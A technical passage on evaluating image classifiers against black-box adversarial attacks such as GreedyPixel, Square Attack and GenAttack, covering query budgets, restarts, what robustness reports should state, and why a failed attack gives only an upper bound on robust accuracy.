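GreedyPixel shows how much a limited query budget can favour coarse changes. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack that changes squares of pixels cannot produce every pattern of individual pixel changes, so it might not find the best one even with unlimited queries. Their attack tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for the three colours of one pixel, keeps the best if it lowers the loss, and moves to the next pixel. One pass takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 × 224 image. With at most 20,000 queries at ε = 4/255, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image but on only 60% of ImageNet images for ResNet-50, because it could reach just 5% of the pixels in each ImageNet image. It also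 uses a second model's gradients to choose which pixels to try first, which gives it more information than a purely score-based attack has.

### What a robustness report should state

Readers can judge a robustness test only if they know what the attack was allowed to do:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Task | Targeted or untargeted, the choice of images and targets, and the model's accuracy before the attack |
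| Perturbation limit | ε, the pixel scale, and the largest change in the saved images |
| Query budget | All calls to the model per image, with tuning queries listed separately |
| Settings | Code version, starting images, noise grid, population size, selection and mutation |
| Seeds | The number of random seeds and the result for each |
| Restarts | The number per image and the queries they used in total |
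| Failures | Success rates at several budgets, with every attacked image in the total |
| Defence | Whether the attack queried the complete defended model, and how the tester adapted the attack to it |

Seeds and restarts need separate entries. Results for several seeds show how much a single run depends on luck, whereas with restarts the tester counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. An attack with a 30% chance of breaking an image in one run has an 83% chance of breaking it at least once in five independent runs, but it may use five times as many queries.

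Restarts can greatly increase the number of queries an attack uses. On a public MNIST challenge at ε = 0.3, Square Attack reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 88.25%. It used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or one million queries per image, so reporting only the budget of a single run would understate the total fiftyfold. Roith and colleagues divided the same total budget unequally among five runs of consensus-based optimisation, which reduced accuracy to 88.53%.

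For a randomised defence, the report also needs to include how many queries the attack averages per candidate and how often each finished image still fools the model on new queries.

### Why a failed attack does not show robustness

A model's robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack tries only some of those changes, so its result is an upper bound:

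robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Each additional success lowers the bound, but a failure doesn't change it. If GenAttack fails on all of 100 randomly chosen images, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the same attack with the same settings would succeed on less than about 3% of similar images. This result doesn't show how often a different attack, or the same attack with more queries, would succeed.

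Attacks with the same query budget can differ widely in success rate. Ughi and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, allowing each attack 15,000 queries at ε = 0.1. The Parsimonious attack succeeded in 33% of cases, Square Attack in 7%, and GenAttack in less than 7%.

Ughi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a defence with as many kinds of attack as possible. A tester with only score access could run Square Attack, the Parsimonious attack and a genetic attack on the same images, and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. A tester with the weights should add a gradient-based attack adapted to the defence. If only the genetic attack fails, the model is not robust. If all of them fail on most images, the report should still state the attacks and budgets, for example "GenAttack broke 12 of 200 images within 10,000 queries at ε = 0.05",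 rather than call the model "94% robust".
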